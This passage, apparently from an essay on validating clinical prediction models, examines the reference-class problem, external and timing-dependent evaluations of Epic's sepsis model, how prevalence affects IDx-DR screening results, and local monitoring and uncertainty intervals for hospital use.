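Every patient belongs to many groups at once. An illness has a different frequency in each, and it is unclear which frequency is the patient's own risk. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. *Predicting Adverse Health Outcomes in Long-Term Survivors of a Childhood Cancer* explains that a predicted 11% risk of cardiovascular disease means that about 11 of 100 people with the same risk factors will develop it. But the developers chose which risk factors to include. A model that also used kidney disease would group the patient with different people and might predict a 16% risk for her, and both models could be perfectly calibrated.

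*The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* shows that, in English primary care, patients' predicted risks of cardiovascular disease changed considerably with the choice of inputs, the handling of missing data, and whether the model allowed for changes in the disease's incidence. The usual performance measures did not reveal this instability. Across England, 3.8 million patients could be misclassified as needing statins, depending on the model.

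Some of these disagreements have a right answer. Most of the 3.8 million came from the trend over time, and researchers can check whether a model captures that trend correctly. When two well-calibrated models disagree because one uses more information about the patient, a doctor has reason to prefer that model, provided its developers had enough data. No rule settles every case, but the same is true of drugs and blood tests, so the reference-class problem is not an objection to algorithms in particular.

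### The Epic Sepsis Model

The relevant group for a hospital is its own patients, but developers have usually tested their model on patients from elsewhere. Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company had used data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

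*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. It generated alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis, and most of those received timely antibiotics. The other 183 received them late, which is about one patient for every 38 stays with an alert.

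Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh thought that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

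*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the timing mattered by varying which predictions counted. The study used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
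| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before any sign of treatment, such as an order for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, the model did no better than picking patients at random. Jenna Wiens, another of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

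When all predictions were counted, including those made after treatment began, the model did better at Michigan than Epic had reported. The low external figure therefore seems to reflect the timing of predictions more than a change of patients. A hospital that tested the model on its own wards but included those late predictions would have found the result reassuring. The timing problem affected predictions for patients in general, although Hanhart and Zohar cite the 2021 study as an example of mistakes that fall on particular groups of patients.

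The sepsis model's performance also depended on the patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 for the model in nine hospitals of one network. According to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, it did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very ill. Performance does not always fall this far below the vendor's figure. For Epic's model of general deterioration, Patel and colleagues found a pooled external AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.80 in Epic's own data.

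Epic responded to the 2021 study by saying that a higher alert threshold would reduce false positives, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It would, but the model would then miss even more cases, and its AUROC would not change. Epic also told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had published on the model's benefits for patients. The model could benefit patients, since an alert might prompt staff to act on a suspicion they already have, but showing this would take a controlled study.

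The second version, released in 2022, is much better. Epic addressed several of these criticisms, and hospitals can now retrain the model on their own patients. In a 2026 study, Wong and colleagues tested it on patients seen between August 2023 and March 2025 at four health systems that had retrained it.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
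| Score cut-off that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site. Its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis. But a hospital could not safely copy another's cut-off. Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had used Emory's cut-off of 37.

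On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that hour. Counting those patients as missed lowers the share of cases the model caught at Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

These figures treat a whole hospital stay as one case, but a nurse has to respond to individual alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the second version on 31,951 stays near Boston, without retraining it locally. When they judged each stay by its highest relevant score, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked scores repeatedly during each stay against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and there were 24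 false alerts for every true one.

The usual method overstates the model's performance because it relies on hindsight. For patients who developed sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours beforehand and ignores false alerts earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis typically stayed less than five hours, compared with nearly a week for patients with sepsis, so they had less time to set off a false alert. Local training may greatly improve single predictions. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 over eight hours for a locally trained version, though they calculated it slightly differently.

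### Screening for diabetic eye disease

A system may also fail in a new place because it cannot reliably use the data that staff there give it. Theunissen and Browning describe Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. Google trained it on sharp, well-lit, centred photographs, and it was about 90% accurate, roughly as accurate as a person. In clinics, many photographs were off-centre, dim or slightly blurred, and the system did much worse on these or could not read them at all.

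An accuracy figure that covers only readable photographs does not show this problem. For example, if a system correctly classifies 90% of the photographs it accepts but rejects one in five, only 72% of patients get a correct answer from it, and the clinic has to examine the rejected fifth another way. A clinic with older cameras could anticipate this if the development record stated how staff took the test photographs and how many the researchers discarded.

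Even if a device performs in the clinic exactly as it did in its trial, what a single result means depends on who is being screened. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which Hanhart and Zohar describe as the first system in any specialty to read retinal photographs and give a diagnosis without a doctor's review. In its main trial, it flagged 87.2% of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of people without it (its specificity). The table applies these figures to 10,000 people in each of two imaginary clinics.

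| | 20% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease, flagged | 1,744 | 436 |
| Have the disease, cleared | 256 | 64 |
| Do not have it, flagged | 744 | 884 |
| Do not have it, cleared | 7,256 | 8,616 |
| **Chance that a flagged person has it** | 70% | 33% |
| **Chance that a cleared person has it** | 3.4% | 0.7% |

The device is equally accurate in both clinics, but a patient it flags probably has the disease in one and probably does not in the other.

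Hanhart and Zohar imagine a trainee whose patient is 58, has had type 2 diabetes for 15 years, and has just received a negative result from IDx-DR. They note that the trial recruited extra people likely to have the disease, so the disease's prevalence in the trial differs from its prevalence in the clinic. They conclude that the trainee cannot determine from the trial or the device's clearance whether to rely on the result. The table suggests this is too pessimistic. If the disease is rarer in the clinic than in the trial, a negative result should be more reassuring.

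Choosing the column that describes this patient is harder. Perhaps 5% of everyone the clinic screens has the disease, but 20% of those who have had diabetes for 15 years. The chance that the device missed the disease is nearly five times as high in the second group, though below 4% in both. The device may also be less sensitive for this patient than it was in the trial, because the photograph was only just good enough for the device to accept. If the device catches only 70% of cases in photographs like that, the chance of a missed case rises to about 8% in the higher-risk group. The trainee can use this range to decide whether to ask a specialist to look at the photograph, so it is more useful than Hanhart and Zohar's argument suggests.

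### Testing and monitoring locally

A hospital can test a model on its own patients, rather than rely on results from patients elsewhere, by running it silently. The model then scores patients, but staff do not see the scores. Dutta and colleagues ran a sepsis model this way for more than five months before considering clinical use. They needed the vendor's list of inputs to match them to their own records, and the definition of sepsis to train the model locally. A hospital without this part of the development record would struggle to set up the model correctly or to interpret a disappointing result.

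A silent test does not show how staff will respond to alerts, and it can mislead if the outcome is poorly defined. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians reviewed vignettes from eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patients met Sepsis-3, the research definition that Epic's second version uses. At Emory, the median warning came 1.9 hours before that point, so by these clinicians' standard, many of the warnings came too late.

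A good local result can also go out of date. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes an analysis by the news site STAT in which an algorithm's predictive value dropped significantly after the covid-19 pandemic changed who was in hospital. Dutta and colleagues checked performance every week and detected no such drift, but their test lasted less than six months.

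Monitoring becomes harder once staff can see the alerts, because the alerts may change the data. Suppose a model sends 100 alerts, 20 of them for patients with sepsis, and doctors order cultures and antibiotics for many of the other 80. The Sepsis-3 criteria use these orders to identify suspected infection, so a patient whose organs are failing for another reason may now count as a sepsis case. If ten of these patients do, the share of correct alerts appears to rise from 20% to 30%, although the model is no better. Wong and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that sepsis rates had not changed significantly after the new version arrived.

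Small hospitals will also be slow to notice a decline in a model's performance. If a model that used to catch 60% of cases now catches 50%, a hospital needs roughly 100 cases before a 95% confidence interval around the new figure excludes the old one. A hospital with 150 cases a year would take eight months to see that many. It can check sooner whether the model's inputs have changed, but only if it has a record of how they were distributed in the training data.

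### Results for patients like this one

Subgroup results can provide evidence about patients more like the one being treated. In Dutta and colleagues' test, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and a model can easily rank most of those people below the very ill. The 0.75 is therefore more relevant to a doctor on a ward. The same effect may partly explain why Epic's second version had its highest AUROCs at Emory and MetroHealth, where the typical encounter lasted about five hours.

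The model's error rates varied widely with age in Tuttle and colleagues' hospitals. At the cut-off they used, it flagged 32% of the patients over 69 who did not have sepsis, but under 1% of those younger than 34. It also missed 65% of the sepsis cases in the younger group, though there were only 54 cases, so the true share could easily be anywhere from about half to three-quarters. Developers with data from many hospitals could publish more precise estimates for small groups. Their records can also show whether a group was in the training data at all, which reviewers need to know to rate applicability.

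Subgroup results still don't distinguish between people in the same group. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, recommend calculating an interval around each individual's predicted risk. They built two models of death within 30 days of a heart attack, one from 40,830 patients and the other from a random 500 of them. They then used bootstrapping to measure how much each model's predictions for the same five people varied across samples. The smaller model gave one person a risk of 24%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%. Because that interval includes risks well below and well above 20%, the model is little help to a doctor who would change the treatment at 20%.

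Such intervals are wider for people with rare combinations of characteristics, so they also show whom the data represented poorly. To calculate them for an existing model, a hospital needs the bootstrap models, a statistical summary of the uncertainty in the model's weights, or the original data and code. Most models provide only a single number. A hospital can instead use its own test data, but the interval then applies to everyone with the same predicted risk. In a breast cancer example from Riley and colleagues, the actual risk for patients with a predicted risk of 20% was probably between 25% and 45%.

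That model's predictions were too low for those patients, and an interval from the development data might not have revealed the error. These intervals show how much a prediction depends on which patients happened to be in the sample. They can be narrow and still wrong if the model is badly calibrated for the hospital's patients. They also do not normally include the uncertainty from modelling choices, which changed many predictions in English primary care.

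### When a patient is unlike the training data

A doctor would most like to know when a patient is unlike anyone the developers studied, but the model's confidence is a poor guide to this. In a logistic regression, for example, an input far outside the training range can push the predicted risk close to 0% or 100%, so the output may look most certain where the developers had no data. A heat map is not a dependable warning either, since explanations offset little of the harm from a biased model in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

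Separate software can compare each new patient with the training patients and warn the doctor if few were similar. This software needs the training data, or at least a summary of which values occurred together, which normally only the developer has. Someone must also decide what differences between patients matter, and this is the reference-class problem again. If the software compares patients on hundreds of measurements, almost everyone will be unusual in some way, and staff may learn to ignore the warnings.

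Epic's rule about the first hour is a simple version of such a warning. It stops hospitals from using scores Epic had found unstable, but it left 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases without a usable score in time. Those patients still needed a doctor or nurse to notice they were ill, just as patients with unreadable photographs still needed an eye examination.

Such software cannot detect a difference that the inputs do not record. In the earlier example, a seizure raised the patient's lactate, but his recorded measurements may look just like those of many patients with sepsis in the training data.
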